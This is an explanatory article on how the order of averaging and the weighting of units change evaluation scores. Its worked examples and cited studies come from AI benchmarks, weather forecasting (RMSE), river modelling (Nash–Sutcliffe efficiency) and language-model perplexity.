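# Order of Aggregation in AI Evaluation Metrics and the Heterogeneity It Hides

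## Why averaging before or after a transformation gives different answers

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Usually the tester gives a model a fixed set of tasks (a benchmark), scores the responses and reports one number. Others use that number to rank models, track progress or judge whether a model is safe enough for some purpose. The number may summarise many thousands of results, and there is generally more than one reasonable way to calculate it.

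Benchmark results are averaged in layers. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a tester may let the model attempt each task several times. Attempts make up the result for a task, tasks make up subgroups (school subjects, say, or software projects), and subgroups make up the benchmark. Researchers who study training add another layer by training the same model several times from different random starting points, or seeds, and repeating the whole test on each copy. A *unit* is anything a calculation averages over, whether an attempt, a task, a subgroup or a seed.

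lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics*, part of the manual for a widely used testing program, sets out the lower layers as a sequence: score each response, reduce the repeated attempts at one task to a single value, then aggregate the values over tasks. Plain averages are available for both reducing and aggregating, but so are other operations. A tester can reduce attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and can aggregate tasks with perplexity, which takes the exponential of an average logarithm.

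Pass@k and the exponential are nonlinear. A step is linear if its graph is a straight line, so that adding one point to the input always changes the output by the same amount. Squares, square roots, logarithms, absolute values, maxima and most ratios are also nonlinear. When a metric includes a nonlinear step, the tester has to decide whether to average before or after it, and that decision is the *order of aggregation*. Often the choice is between a *pooled score*, which applies the metric once to all the data, and a *per-unit average*, which applies the metric within each unit and then averages the results.

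### Jensen's inequality

Suppose two units have the values 1 and 3, and the nonlinear step is squaring. Averaging first gives 2, which squares to 4. Squaring first gives 1 and 9, which average to 5. Both calculations are correct and use the same data, but the second score is 25% higher.

The Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved the general rule in 1906. For a convex function, whose graph bends upward, as the square's does, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. For a concave function, whose graph bends downward, the average of the function is at most the function of the average. For example, the square roots of 1 and 9 average to 2, while the square root of 5, the average of 1 and 9, is about 2.24. The convex case can be seen by drawing a straight line between the points on the squaring curve above 1 and 3. The midpoint of the line is at height 5, the average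 of the squares, and the curve directly beneath it is at height 4, the square of the average. An upward-bending curve always lies below the line between any two of its points.

How big is the gap? Call the function g and the mean of the units m, and write each unit's value as m + d. For small d, g(m + d) is roughly g(m) + g′(m)·d + ½·g″(m)·d², where g′ is the slope of the curve at m and g″, the second derivative, measures how sharply it bends there. Now average over the units. The deviations d cancel out, and the squared deviations average to the variance, which leaves

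average of g(x) − g(average of x) ≈ ½ · g″(m) · variance of x.

For squaring, g″ is 2 everywhere and the variance of 1 and 3 is 1, so the formula gives the exact gap, 1. For other functions, the formula is an approximation that gets worse as the units spread out. With the fourth power, it gives a gap of 24 for the values 1 and 3, while the true gap is 25. For 0 and 4, which have the same mean, it gives 96, while the true gap is 112.

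Biologists know the problem as the fallacy of the average. In *Performance in a variable world*, Denny (2019) considers an animal whose body temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C. Its average metabolic rate is lower than its rate at a steady 26°C, because the curve relating metabolic rate to temperature is concave there. A swing from 16°C to 36°C lowers the average further. Denny trusts the variance formula only while the swings are small compared with the range of temperatures the animal can survive. For larger swings, Denny recommends evaluating the curve at many sampled temperatures and averaging the results. An evaluator who has kept the per-unit results can similarly compute the score both ways. The formula is then mainly useful for predicting which score will be higher and roughly by how much.

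### When the order can change a ranking

The formula implies that the order makes no difference if g is linear, because g″ is then zero, or if all the units have the same value, because the variance is then zero.

A single metric can include both a step where the order of averaging matters and one where it doesn't. In *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026) test route-planning software by running it repeatedly with different seeds. They measure the gap between a route's cost z and a reference cost r as (z − r)/(z + r), and follow it over the length of the run. Suppose the reference cost is 100 and two runs stand at 100 and 300. Their gaps are 0 and 0.5, which average to 0.25, but averaging the costs first gives 200, which has a gap of 0.33. The next step, averaging the gap over time, is linear, so averaging the two gap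 curves and then taking the area gives the same answer as averaging the two areas.

This difference does not necessarily change a ranking, since every model's score may shift by a similar amount. But suppose higher is better, model A scores 1 and 3 on two units, and model B scores 2.1 on both. If we average first and then square, B leads by 4.41 to 4. If we square first and then average, A leads by 5 to 4.41. The average square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so two models with equal variances keep their order. A overtakes B only if its variance exceeds B's by more than the difference between their squared means. Here the variances differ by 1 and the squared means by 0.41.

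For other functions, "spread" has to cover more than variance. Suppose the transformation is cubing, A scores 1, 1 and 4, and B scores 0.1, 3.1 and 3.1. Both variances are 2 and B has the slightly higher mean, yet the cubes average 22 for A and about 19.9 for B, because A's long tail is at the top and B's is at the bottom. No increasing function can cause a swap if B's results are A's results with the same amount added to each, which is a stronger condition than equal variance.

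An increasing function applied once, after all the averaging, cannot change a ranking, because the larger of two final averages also has the larger square root, logarithm or exponential. The same function can change the ranking if it is applied to each unit before the averaging. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (2024) makes this point about search algorithms that compare two candidates over several noisy trials. An increasing transformation preserves the result of each single comparison but may reverse the comparison of averages. The paper also analyses an alternative that records only the winner of each paired trial and averages the wins. No increasing transformation can change that average, but a narrow win counts for as much as a large one. Under this rule, models A and B in the squaring example tie at one unit each.

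Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, give a case from image segmentation in which only the order changes. A segmentation program marks the pixels that belong to an object. It assigns each pixel a confidence, a threshold turns the confidences into a shape, and the score is the overlap between that shape and the true one. Researchers often report the score at the best threshold. Taking a maximum is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average score cannot fall when each image gets its own best threshold instead of sharing one. Pang and Zhao built four kinds of flawed prediction for 300 synthetic images and scored them both ways.

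| Kind of prediction | Average over images, then take the best threshold | Take the best threshold per image, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, high confidence | 0.716 | 0.762 |
| Low confidence | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Shapes too large | 0.535 | 0.574 |
| Small parts missing | 0.555 | 0.557 |

The low-confidence predictions score the same to three decimals in both columns, as expected if nearly all of those images peak at the same threshold. The oversized shapes gain 0.039 and the shapes with missing parts gain 0.002, which reverses their ranking. When Pang and Zhao reported the mean over thresholds instead of the maximum, the order of averaging had no effect, because the mean is linear. The left-hand column suits a system that must use one threshold for every image. The right-hand column is closer to an upper bound, reachable only by choosing the best threshold for each image. Because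 the images are artificial, the table shows that a ranking can reverse but not how often this happens.

### Order, weighting and estimation bias

The two columns differ in their *estimand*, the exact quantity that a reported score should estimate. The term comes from statistics, and medical researchers have recently emphasized it. *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), a consensus guideline for clinical trials, distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number).

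Changing the order of aggregation changes the estimand, but so does changing the weights of the units, and the two are easily confused. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has 57 subtasks of unequal size. lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks* explains that the program weights them by their number of questions, which amounts to merging them into one dataset. A tester can also choose equal weights. If a model gets 80% on a subject with 200 questions and 40% on a subject with 50, weighting by size gives 72% and equal weighting gives 60%. The averages differ because the model does better on the larger subject, not because of Jensen's inequality, since the calculation involves no nonlinear function.

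Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applies this to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The raw success rate is the share of the 500 tasks that an AI agent solved, while a project-level average gives each project equal weight. An agent that leads by 0.792 to 0.788 on the raw rate may not lead on the project-level average. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that a uniform average over test items implicitly treats every item as equally valuable.

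Changing only the weights can change an average substantially. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines a bridge that alternates spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends four fifths of the crossing on the long spans, so the average weighted by time on each span is 6.8 metres. The long spans represent regions where an AI model is unreliable, and a user who doesn't know where they are encounters them more often than their number would suggest.

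Estimation bias is a separate problem, though Jensen's inequality causes some of it. Suppose a single unit has a true value of 2, and a noisy measurement returns 1 or 3 with equal chance. The estimand is the square of the true value, 4. A tester who squares one reading will get 5 on average. Averaging two readings before squaring lowers this to 4.5, averaging ten lowers it to 4.1, and the excess keeps shrinking with more readings. In the first example, the values 1 and 3 were real differences between units, which is what *heterogeneity* means here, and more data would not close the gap between 4 and 5. A tester can therefore attribute a discrepancy to noise if it fades with more attempts per unit.

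*Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Blette and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a hospital trial in which all these effects appear together. The trial compared a sedation protocol with usual care in 2,449 children on ventilators. It assigned treatments to 31 whole groups, or clusters, of 12 to 272 children. One outcome was noisy breathing after removal of the breathing tube. The effect was measured by the odds ratio, which is the odds of this complication under the protocol divided by the odds under usual care.

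- Pooling all the children and computing one odds ratio gave 1.65.
- Taking the logarithm of the odds within each cluster before averaging, still with equal weight for each child, gave 1.83. This is a change of order.
- Returning to the pooled calculation but giving each cluster equal weight gave 1.38. This is a change of weighting.
- Aiming at the same quantity as the 1.83, but using a standard mixed-effects regression, gave 1.54. Here the estimand stays put and the estimator changes. Kahan and colleagues suspect that the regression leans towards the smaller clusters, where the effect looked weaker.

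The margins of error are wide, from 0.87 to 2.19 for the 1.38 and from 1.06 to 3.14 for the 1.83, and the difference between small and large clusters could be chance. Still, the 1.83 is statistically significant and the 1.38 is not. If the trial had reported a difference in proportions, pooling the clusters first would have given the same answer as calculating the difference in each cluster and then averaging, provided the weights were the same, because subtraction is linear. The later guideline therefore asks researchers to state the weighting, and also the order of aggregation for measures where it changes the result.

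### What a plain average hides

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is linear, like a difference in proportions. With fixed weights, it comes out the same whether the tester averages over attempts or tasks first, but the units can still differ. NIST's *New Report* (2026), the US standards institute's account of its work on evaluation statistics, gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks for language models. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. NIST fitted a statistical model that splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The models were more consistent on the same question in the table task than in the argument task, but the table questions differed more from one another.

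In an extreme case, one model could solve half of its tasks on every attempt and the rest never, while another solved every task on half of its attempts. Both would average 50%. To distinguish them, a tester has to report how much success rates vary across tasks or apply a nonlinear transformation such as pass@k to each task before averaging.

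## Root mean squared error in weather and river forecasting

Root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far forecasts fall from what happened. To calculate it, forecasters square each error, average the squares and take the square root, which returns the result to the original units. If a temperature forecast misses by 1°C in one town and 7°C in another, the squares average to 25 and the RMSE is 5°C. The mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors, is 4°C. RMSE is higher because squaring gives large misses extra weight.

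A global weather forecast has an error at every point on a map, and a tester scores hundreds of forecasts from different dates. The tester can take the square root of each date's mean squared error and average the roots, or average the squared errors over all dates and take one root at the end. Weather researchers have published both kinds of score under the same name.

### Two versions of WeatherBench

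WeatherBench is a public benchmark for forecasting models that learn from past weather data. The first version, released in 2020, computed an RMSE over the map for each forecast and then averaged over forecasts. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, moved the average over dates inside the square root:

- First version: average over dates of √(average over the map of error²)
- Second version: √(average over dates and the map of error²)

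In both versions each grid point counts in proportion to its area, because the cells of a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles.

The second formula matches the practice of the weather services. In 2011, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) made the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) its lead centre for comparing forecast accuracy, according to ECMWF. Under a draft of the shared rules, WMO's *Standardized verification of deterministic NWP products* (2012), forecasting centres should convert nonlinear scores to a linear measure before averaging them over a period. For RMSE, that means averaging the mean squared errors. This is convenient for organisations that exchange scores every month, because they can combine the monthly scores into the RMSE for a longer period. Suppose a model's RMSE is 3 in one month and 4 in the next, with equal numbers of forecasts.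 The plain average is 3.5, but the squares average to 12.5, so the RMSE for the two months together is the square root of that, 3.54.

WeatherBench 2 also reports an anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast and observed departures from normal weather for the time of year. Rather than pooling all dates, Rasp and colleagues calculate the correlation over the map for each date, then take a plain average over dates. The WMO draft instead prescribes averaging the correlations after a Z-transform, which stretches the scale near 1. The plain average of correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.70, while the WMO method gives about 0.77.

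Rasp and colleagues compared the old and new RMSE formulas and found that they differed by less than 2% on average. The benchmark's later software, WeatherBench-X, uses the new order by design. Its *Metrics* documentation describes every metric as a function of averaged statistics, and *Implement a new metric* uses RMSE as its example, averaging the squared errors before taking the root.

Both formulas still appear in other researchers' recent papers. *Smoothness Errors in Dynamics Models and How to Avoid Them* (2026) explicitly adopts the WeatherBench 2 convention. The average over time is also inside the root in *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026), *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) and *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* (2025). It is outside the root in *Climate Physics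 Dynamic Matching* (2026), *A Physics-preserved Transfer Learning Method for Differential Equations* (2025) and *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025). The last of these and *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* use different formulas, but both cite WeatherBench as the source.

Papers on the best-known AI weather models also differ in where they place the average. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), which introduced NeuralGCM, puts it inside the root. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced Aurora, and *Aardvark weather* (2024) put it outside. A table combining RMSEs from both groups would mix two estimands.

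### How far apart the two scores can be

For RMSE, the gap has an exact formula. Suppose there are several units of equal size, such as dates, and their RMSEs have mean m and standard deviation s. Squaring a unit's RMSE recovers its mean squared error, and averaging these gives the mean squared error of the pooled data. Since an average of squares equals the squared mean plus the variance,

pooled RMSE = √(m² + s²) = m · √(1 + c²),

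where c = s/m is the coefficient of variation, the spread of the per-unit RMSEs relative to their mean. If the units differ in size, the same relation holds with m and s weighted by size. The pooled RMSE is never below the average RMSE, as Jensen's inequality requires.

| Coefficient of variation, c | Excess of pooled RMSE over average RMSE |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% |
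| 1.0 | 41.4% |
| 2.0 | 123.6% |

A 2% gap therefore corresponds to a c of about 0.2, which means the RMSE of a typical date is within about a fifth of the average. The published 2% is itself an average, so c could be larger for some variables or lead times (how far ahead the forecast looks).

A small c makes sense for global forecasts. WeatherBench 2 scores them on a 1.5-degree grid of about 29,000 points. On any date, some regions are easy to forecast and others are hard, so averaging over the grid removes much of the variation before the tester takes a root. A single town has no such averaging, and neither does a set of unrelated AI tasks, so the gap there could be far more than 2%.

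The average RMSE also depends on what counts as a unit. Suppose the forecaster who missed by 1°C and 7°C is exactly right in both towns the next day. The daily RMSEs are 5°C and 0°C, which average to 2.5°C. If each town on each day is its own unit, every RMSE is the size of one error, and the average is the mean absolute error, 2°C. Pooling all four errors gives an RMSE of 3.54°C, regardless of how they are grouped. The first WeatherBench formula thus gives a score between the mean absolute error and the pooled RMSE.

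### When the choice changes a ranking

Suppose model A has an RMSE of 1 on one task and 5 on another, while model B has 3.2 on both. A has the better (lower) average RMSE, at 3.0 versus 3.2, but B has the better pooled RMSE, at 3.2 versus 3.61. The coefficient of variation of A's RMSE across the two tasks is 0.67, which makes its pooled RMSE 20% higher than its average. B's coefficient of variation is zero, so its pooled and average RMSE are equal.

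If two models have the same c, both scores rise by the same percentage and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can reverse only if the models' c values differ enough to outweigh the gap between their average RMSEs. With c values of 0.25 and 0.15, for example, the averages must be within about 1.9% of each other.

Models tested on the same dates tend to have large errors in the same weather, which makes their coefficients more alike. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) examined three AI models and HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, during the record heatwave of June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest. All four had their largest errors around the peak of the heatwave in the cities studied. The weather seemed to affect the errors more than the forecast's start time did.

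Pasche and colleagues compared the three-day peak of the heatwave with an ordinary three-week period in summer 2022. At lead times beyond a week, the RMSEs of the AI models rose to as much as three times their ordinary-period values or more, while the RMSE of HRES rose to as much as twice its ordinary-period value. At lead times up to 6.5 days, HRES was more accurate than the AI models in the heatwave but less accurate in the ordinary period. A three-day event is a small sample, and Pasche and colleagues advise caution about the exact ratios.

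Such a pattern could affect a ranking. Suppose an AI model has an RMSE of 1.9 on ordinary dates and 5.7 in heatwaves, while a physics-based model has 2.0 and 4.0. If one date in 25 falls in a heatwave, the AI model has the lower average RMSE (2.05 against 2.08), but the physics-based model has the lower pooled RMSE (2.12 against 2.18).

Pooled RMSE suits users for whom one large error does more harm than several small ones with the same total. A power company, for example, might be able to absorb small errors in forecast demand but have to buy emergency supply after a large one. The average RMSE suits users who want to know how accurate a forecast will be on a typical date, and whose losses rise roughly in proportion to that date's RMSE. It also limits the influence of a single bad date, which is useful if the cause may be faulty data. Users mainly concerned with heatwaves are better served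 by a separate score for those dates, since ordinary dates dominate both scores.

Errors must be on a common scale before either average makes sense. If one task's errors are in degrees and another's are in pascals of air pressure, the task with the larger numbers will dominate. Testers therefore often convert to relative errors, but these are ratios, so testers must also choose whether to average before or after dividing.

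### Averaging before squaring

Testers can also choose whether to average errors before or after squaring them. WeatherBench 2 includes a score called root mean squared bias, which isolates the part of the error that persists from date to date. For each location, it averages the signed errors over dates and squares the result, then averages over locations and takes the root. A location with errors of +2 and −2 on two dates has a bias of zero because the errors cancel, while a location with +2 on both dates has a bias of 2. RMSE, which measures total error, is 2 in both cases.

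A similar choice arises with ensembles, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. *Neural General Circulation Models* and *On the Predictive Skill* both average the forecasts in an ensemble before computing RMSE. Suppose two forecasts miss by +1 and −3. Their average misses by −1, so its squared error is 1, while the individual squared errors average 5. The difference of 4 is the variance between the two forecasts, so whenever an ensemble's members disagree, their average has a lower squared error than the members have on average.

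Rasp and colleagues found that the average of ECMWF's ensemble had a lower RMSE than HRES at longer lead times. The leading single-forecast AI models beat the ensemble average for the first three to six days, after which the ensemble average was best. But the ensemble average is not a realistic forecast of any particular day, because averaging blurs storms that the members put in different places. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* points out that an ensemble of identical blurry forecasts could score well on RMSE and still miss extreme events.

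### The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists, who model the flow of rivers, often prefer a score that accounts for how variable a river is. An error of one cubic metre per second is trivial for a large river in flood but serious for a small stream. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) divides the mean squared error by the variance of the observed flow and subtracts the result from 1:

NSE = 1 − mean squared error / variance of the observations.

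A perfect model scores 1. A model no better than always predicting the average observed flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

A pooled RMSE always lies between the lowest and highest RMSE of its units, but a pooled NSE can be higher than the NSE of every part. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024) named this behaviour the "divide and measure nonconformity" in their paper of that title. In their example, a model has an NSE of 0.77 on one stretch of a river record and 0.75 on the rest, which contains a flood, but 0.80 on the whole record.

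Suppose two equally long periods each have a variance of 1 and a mean squared error of 1, so the NSE is 0 in both. If their average flows differ by 10, the overall average is 5 away from each period's own average, and the variance of the whole record is 1 + 5² = 26. The mean squared error is still 1, so the pooled NSE is 1 − 1/26, or about 0.96. The forecasts are the same, but they are now compared with a single constant that is 5 away from each period's average, instead of with that average itself. This constant is much easier to beat, so the pooled NSE also rewards the model for distinguishing the wet period from the dry one.

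The pooled NSE is always at least L, the lowest NSE of any part. Let W be the average variance within the parts and B the variance between their means, so that the variance of the whole record is W + B. In each part, the mean squared error is at most (1 − L) times the part's variance. Averaged over the parts, the mean squared error is at most (1 − L)·W, and therefore at most (1 − L)·(W + B). Dividing by W + B and subtracting from 1 gives the lower limit. The pooled NSE has no upper limit below 1, because B can be arbitrarily large. If the means in the example differed by 100, the pooled NSE would be 0.9996.

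The pooled score can still be lower than the score of the best part. If two periods have the same average flow and a variance of 1, and their mean squared errors are 1 and 0.01, their scores are 0 and 0.99 and the pooled score is about 0.50. In the public review of Klotz and colleagues' paper, however, the referees Lieke Melsen and Wouter Knoben both described the NSE of a full record as never lower than that of any part. The paper's introduction has similar wording, but its results section gives the correct rule, that only the lowest part's score is a lower bound on the pooled score.

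### Experiments with river records

Klotz and colleagues tested how far an overall Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) score could fall outside the range of the separate scores for low and high flows. They used records from one stream gauge, Priest Brook near Winchendon. They copied the observed flows, added noise and adjusted the result until the simulated flows had chosen NSE values. They fixed the low-flow score at 0.5 and varied both the high-flow score, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the share of the record that counted as low flow.

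The score for the whole record never fell below the range between the two parts' scores, but it often rose above it. The largest excess came when both parts scored 0.5 and low flows made up 90% of the record. When the parts score the same, the range has no width, so any rise above their shared score counts in full as excess. When only the top tenth of the record counts as high flow, its average is furthest from that of the low flows, which makes B large.

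Klotz and colleagues also applied an existing neural network model to 531 river basins. For comparison, they devised the low-effort NSE (LENSE), a variant of NSE with a fixed denominator, the variance of the flow during the model's training period. Because every part has the same denominator, the pooled LENSE is a weighted average of the partial scores and must lie within their range.

In one arid basin, the model's overall NSE was above 0.7, yet in four individual years it was below 0, including two years below −0.5. These low values do not necessarily indicate failure, because the flow varied so little in those years that its yearly average was already an excellent prediction. LENSE did not fall comparably. The year with the worst LENSE, about −0.5, had an NSE above 0. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the flow that year was highly variable and the model simulated it badly, but the large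 denominator in NSE partly concealed this. They present LENSE as an aid to understanding rather than a replacement for NSE.

The effect can also change a ranking. For example, a quiet period might have a variance of 1 and a flood period a variance of 100, with equal lengths and the same average flow. If model A has mean squared errors of 0.5 and 60 in the two periods, and model B has 0.8 and 40, A leads on the average of the two NSEs, by 0.45 to 0.40, but B leads on the pooled NSE, by 0.60 to 0.40. The variances are those of the observed flow and are the same for both models, so averaging the NSEs amounts to averaging the squared errors with weights of 1 and 1/100. The pooled NSE weights the squared errors equally, so the much larger flood errors determine the ranking.

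A flood forecaster would generally want the pooled score. A reservoir manager who needs good forecasts in the dry season should prefer a separate score for that season, measured against the season's own average. Melsen noted that anyone who doesn't need a comparison with the average flow can use RMSE instead. Hoshin Gupta, the third referee, saw no problem in principle with a score based on a local average, as long as readers understand that it is local. The trouble comes mainly from comparing such scores across different parts of the data.

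Many studies have found that calibrating a river model on a longer record gives better scores. Melsen also suggested that some of this improvement could come from the NSE itself, if the record used for scoring grew as well. Klotz and colleagues agreed, and recommended keeping the evaluation period fixed while lengthening the calibration record. Knoben thought that studies comparing scores on overlapping periods of the same record might need to be reinterpreted.

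Dividing a record at random causes less trouble than dividing it by season or flow, because random parts tend to have similar means, which makes B small. More data will not remove this trouble if the parts really differ, as wet and dry seasons do. Scores computed for each observation and then averaged, such as mean squared error, avoid the problem.

Limited data can add a separate bias. Knoben asked whether the variance in the LENSE denominator should have the usual correction for small samples. Klotz and colleagues replied that an unbiased denominator would not make the ratio unbiased. If the true numerator and denominator are both 1, and the denominator is equally likely to be estimated as 0.5 or 1.5, the ratio is either 2 or 0.67. It averages 1.33 rather than 1, so the efficiency score is too low on average.

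## Log-loss and perplexity across documents, domains and training seeds

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To test these predictions, an evaluator runs the model over existing text and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The *log-loss* for that token is −ln p, which is 0 if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the mean log-loss per token:

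perplexity = exp(average of −ln p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a log-loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, the same as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. On a single pooled text, they always rank models the same way, but the rankings can differ when an evaluator computes perplexity for each document or domain (a type of text, such as Wikipedia articles or Java code) and averages the results.

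### Four averages of the same two documents

If a model has a log-loss of 2.0 on a 900-token document and 4.0 on a 100-token document, the evaluator has to choose how to weight the two documents as well as the order of aggregation.

| | Weighted by tokens | Documents weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average the log-losses, then take the exponential | 9.0 | 20.1 |
| Take the exponential for each document, then average | 12.1 | 31.0 |

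The top left figure is the ordinary perplexity of the pooled text. The top right figure is the geometric mean of the two documents' perplexities, and the bottom right figure is their arithmetic mean. The same choices exist for domains. An evaluator could also take the exponential for each token and average the resulting values of 1/p, but a single token with a very low probability could then dominate the score. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, the perplexity is 9.5 and the average of 1/p is 251.5.

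The order of aggregation can reverse a ranking even when the weights are equal. Suppose model A has log-losses of 2.0 and 4.0 on two domains of the same size, and model B has 3.1 on both. Averaging the log-losses before converting to perplexity gives 20.1 for A and 22.2 for B, so A ranks higher. Converting each domain's log-loss to perplexity and then averaging gives 31.0 for A and 22.2 for B, so B ranks higher.

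A's perplexities are 7.4 on the easy domain and 54.6 on the hard one, so the hard domain accounts for 88% of the total. An average of perplexities weights the domains equally, but it is more sensitive to changes in log-loss on the hard domain. Cutting the log-loss by 0.1 lowers A's perplexity by 5.2 on the hard domain but only 0.7 on the easy one, while either cut has the same effect on the mean log-loss.

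The gap between the two orders depends here on the absolute spread of the log-losses, whereas for RMSE it depended on the spread relative to the mean. If the log-losses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average perplexity is exp(s²/2) times the exponential of the average log-loss. It is therefore 2% higher when s is 0.2, 13% higher when s is 0.5 and 65% higher when s is 1.

Pooled log-loss, summed over all tokens, gives the probability that the model assigned to the whole text and the file size that a compression program could achieve using the model's predictions. The average of perplexities has no comparable interpretation, but it is sensitive to domains where a model fails badly, so it is useful for detecting those failures.

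### What evaluation suites report

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of lm-evaluation-harness, defines perplexity over the whole dataset. It sums the log-loss over every token in every document, divides by the total number of tokens and takes the exponential once. Longer documents therefore count for more, and there is only one average, so there is no order of averaging to choose.

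Even then, the score depends on what counts as a token. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text, with a total log-loss of 3,000, but one splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their losses per token are 3.0 and 2.4, so their perplexities are 20.1 and 11.0. Biderman and colleagues therefore also report perplexity per word and per byte, as well as bits per byte, which is the total loss in base 2 divided by the text's size in bytes. If this text has 5,000 bytes, both models score 0.87 bits per byte.

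*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 546 domains of English text and code, drawn from 16 sources. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of a billion parameters each on different collections of text and scored them in two ways. The first score, which they call ordinary perplexity, pools the tokens. The second, their macro average, computes a perplexity for each domain and then takes an unweighted average over the domains in a source.

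Most sources in Paloma contribute about the same number of tokens from each of their domains. Within such a source, the macro average and the pooled perplexity give the domains nearly the same weights and differ mainly in the order of averaging and exponentiating. A model trained only on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, had a perplexity as high as 391,171 on scientific papers from arXiv, one of seven domains in the source RedPajama. If its perplexity on each of the other six had been 15, the macro average would be about 55,900 and the pooled perplexity about 64.

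That spike probably reflects formatting more than difficulty with scientific content. RedPajama's arXiv papers contain a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use for typesetting, and the same model had a perplexity of 14 on academic papers from another source. Two other models trained only on web pages had perplexities of 21,652 and 1,409 on Max, a programming language for music. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the filters used to clean each web collection may have removed whole types of text. The three web-only models also stood out under pooling, but the macro average made it easier to see where they failed.

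Paloma's equal samples don't match the mix of text in most training collections, which consist largely of web pages. Magnusson and colleagues provide a formula for users who want a different mix, though they don't use it for their own results:

perplexity = exp(sum over domains of share × mean log-loss),

where each share is the fraction of tokens that the domain would have in the desired mix. The exponential comes last, so the result estimates the pooled perplexity of that mix without running the model again. In the example of models A and B, A has the lower pooled perplexity as long as the hard domain makes up less than 55% of the text. Under a weighted average of perplexities, A leads only if that share is below 31%. Between 31% and 55%, the order of averaging decides the ranking.

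Results from real models suggest that the weights matter. Magnusson and colleagues compared the six models' rankings on Paloma's sources with their ranking on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. The rank correlation was 0.94 for RedPajama and −0.77 for C4. The RedPajama and C4 rankings must therefore differ from each other, so shifting weight from one source to the other would reorder some of the models.

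Pooling can also hide differences within a domain. About 5% of vocabulary entries accounted for roughly half of the total loss because they occur so often. When Magnusson and colleagues compared two sizes of the Pythia model, the larger had lower perplexity in every domain, but the smaller was better at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of vocabulary entries, depending on the source. Most of these were rarer entries, which barely affect perplexity.

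### A small reversal in medical text

In *CardioLM*, Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026) averaged over documents. They took existing models for seven European languages, trained them further on medical text and tested them on 94 fictional cardiology cases, each available in all seven languages. These models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so the score is a pseudo-perplexity. They computed it by hiding each token in turn, taking the log-loss of the model's prediction, then averaging and exponentiating as usual.

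Danu and colleagues report the geometric mean and the median of the documents' perplexities. They omit the arithmetic mean because perplexities have a long upper tail, which affects it more than the other two. The geometric mean equals the exponential of the documents' average log-loss. The median is almost the same whether it is taken before or after the exponential, because the exponential preserves the documents' ranking.

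The median and the geometric mean rank one pair of models differently. On the medical terms in the Italian documents, the further-trained model had a slightly better median than the original, 15.44 against 15.52, but a worse geometric mean, 26.93 against 25.40. The geometric mean takes some account of how bad the worst documents are, which the median ignores. The reversal is fragile, because the medians differ by only 0.5% and the original model was better on both summaries under a second way of hiding tokens.

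The choice between median and geometric mean had a larger effect on the apparent size of an improvement. On Spanish medical terms, further training halved the median, from 14.16 to 6.88, but cut the geometric mean by a factor of 5.5, from 75.06 to 13.61. Neither figure is a good guide to usefulness. Further training cut pseudo-perplexity by up to a factor of eight, but when Danu and colleagues used the models to find diseases, symptoms, procedures and medications in text, the accuracy score changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

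In the Italian case, the model ranking reverses between the geometric mean and the median. Neither *CardioLM* nor *Paloma* reports two models whose ranking reverses solely because losses are exponentiated before averaging rather than after.

### Average loss and the loss of an average prediction

Researchers who train a model from several seeds must also choose whether to average before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose two training runs assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct answer to a question. Their log-losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average to 1.20. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5, which has a log-loss of 0.69.

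The 1.20 is the expected loss of one run picked at random. The 0.69 is the loss of an ensemble, a system that runs both models and averages their predictions. An ensemble's loss cannot exceed the average loss of its members, which is also true of squared error in weather ensembles.

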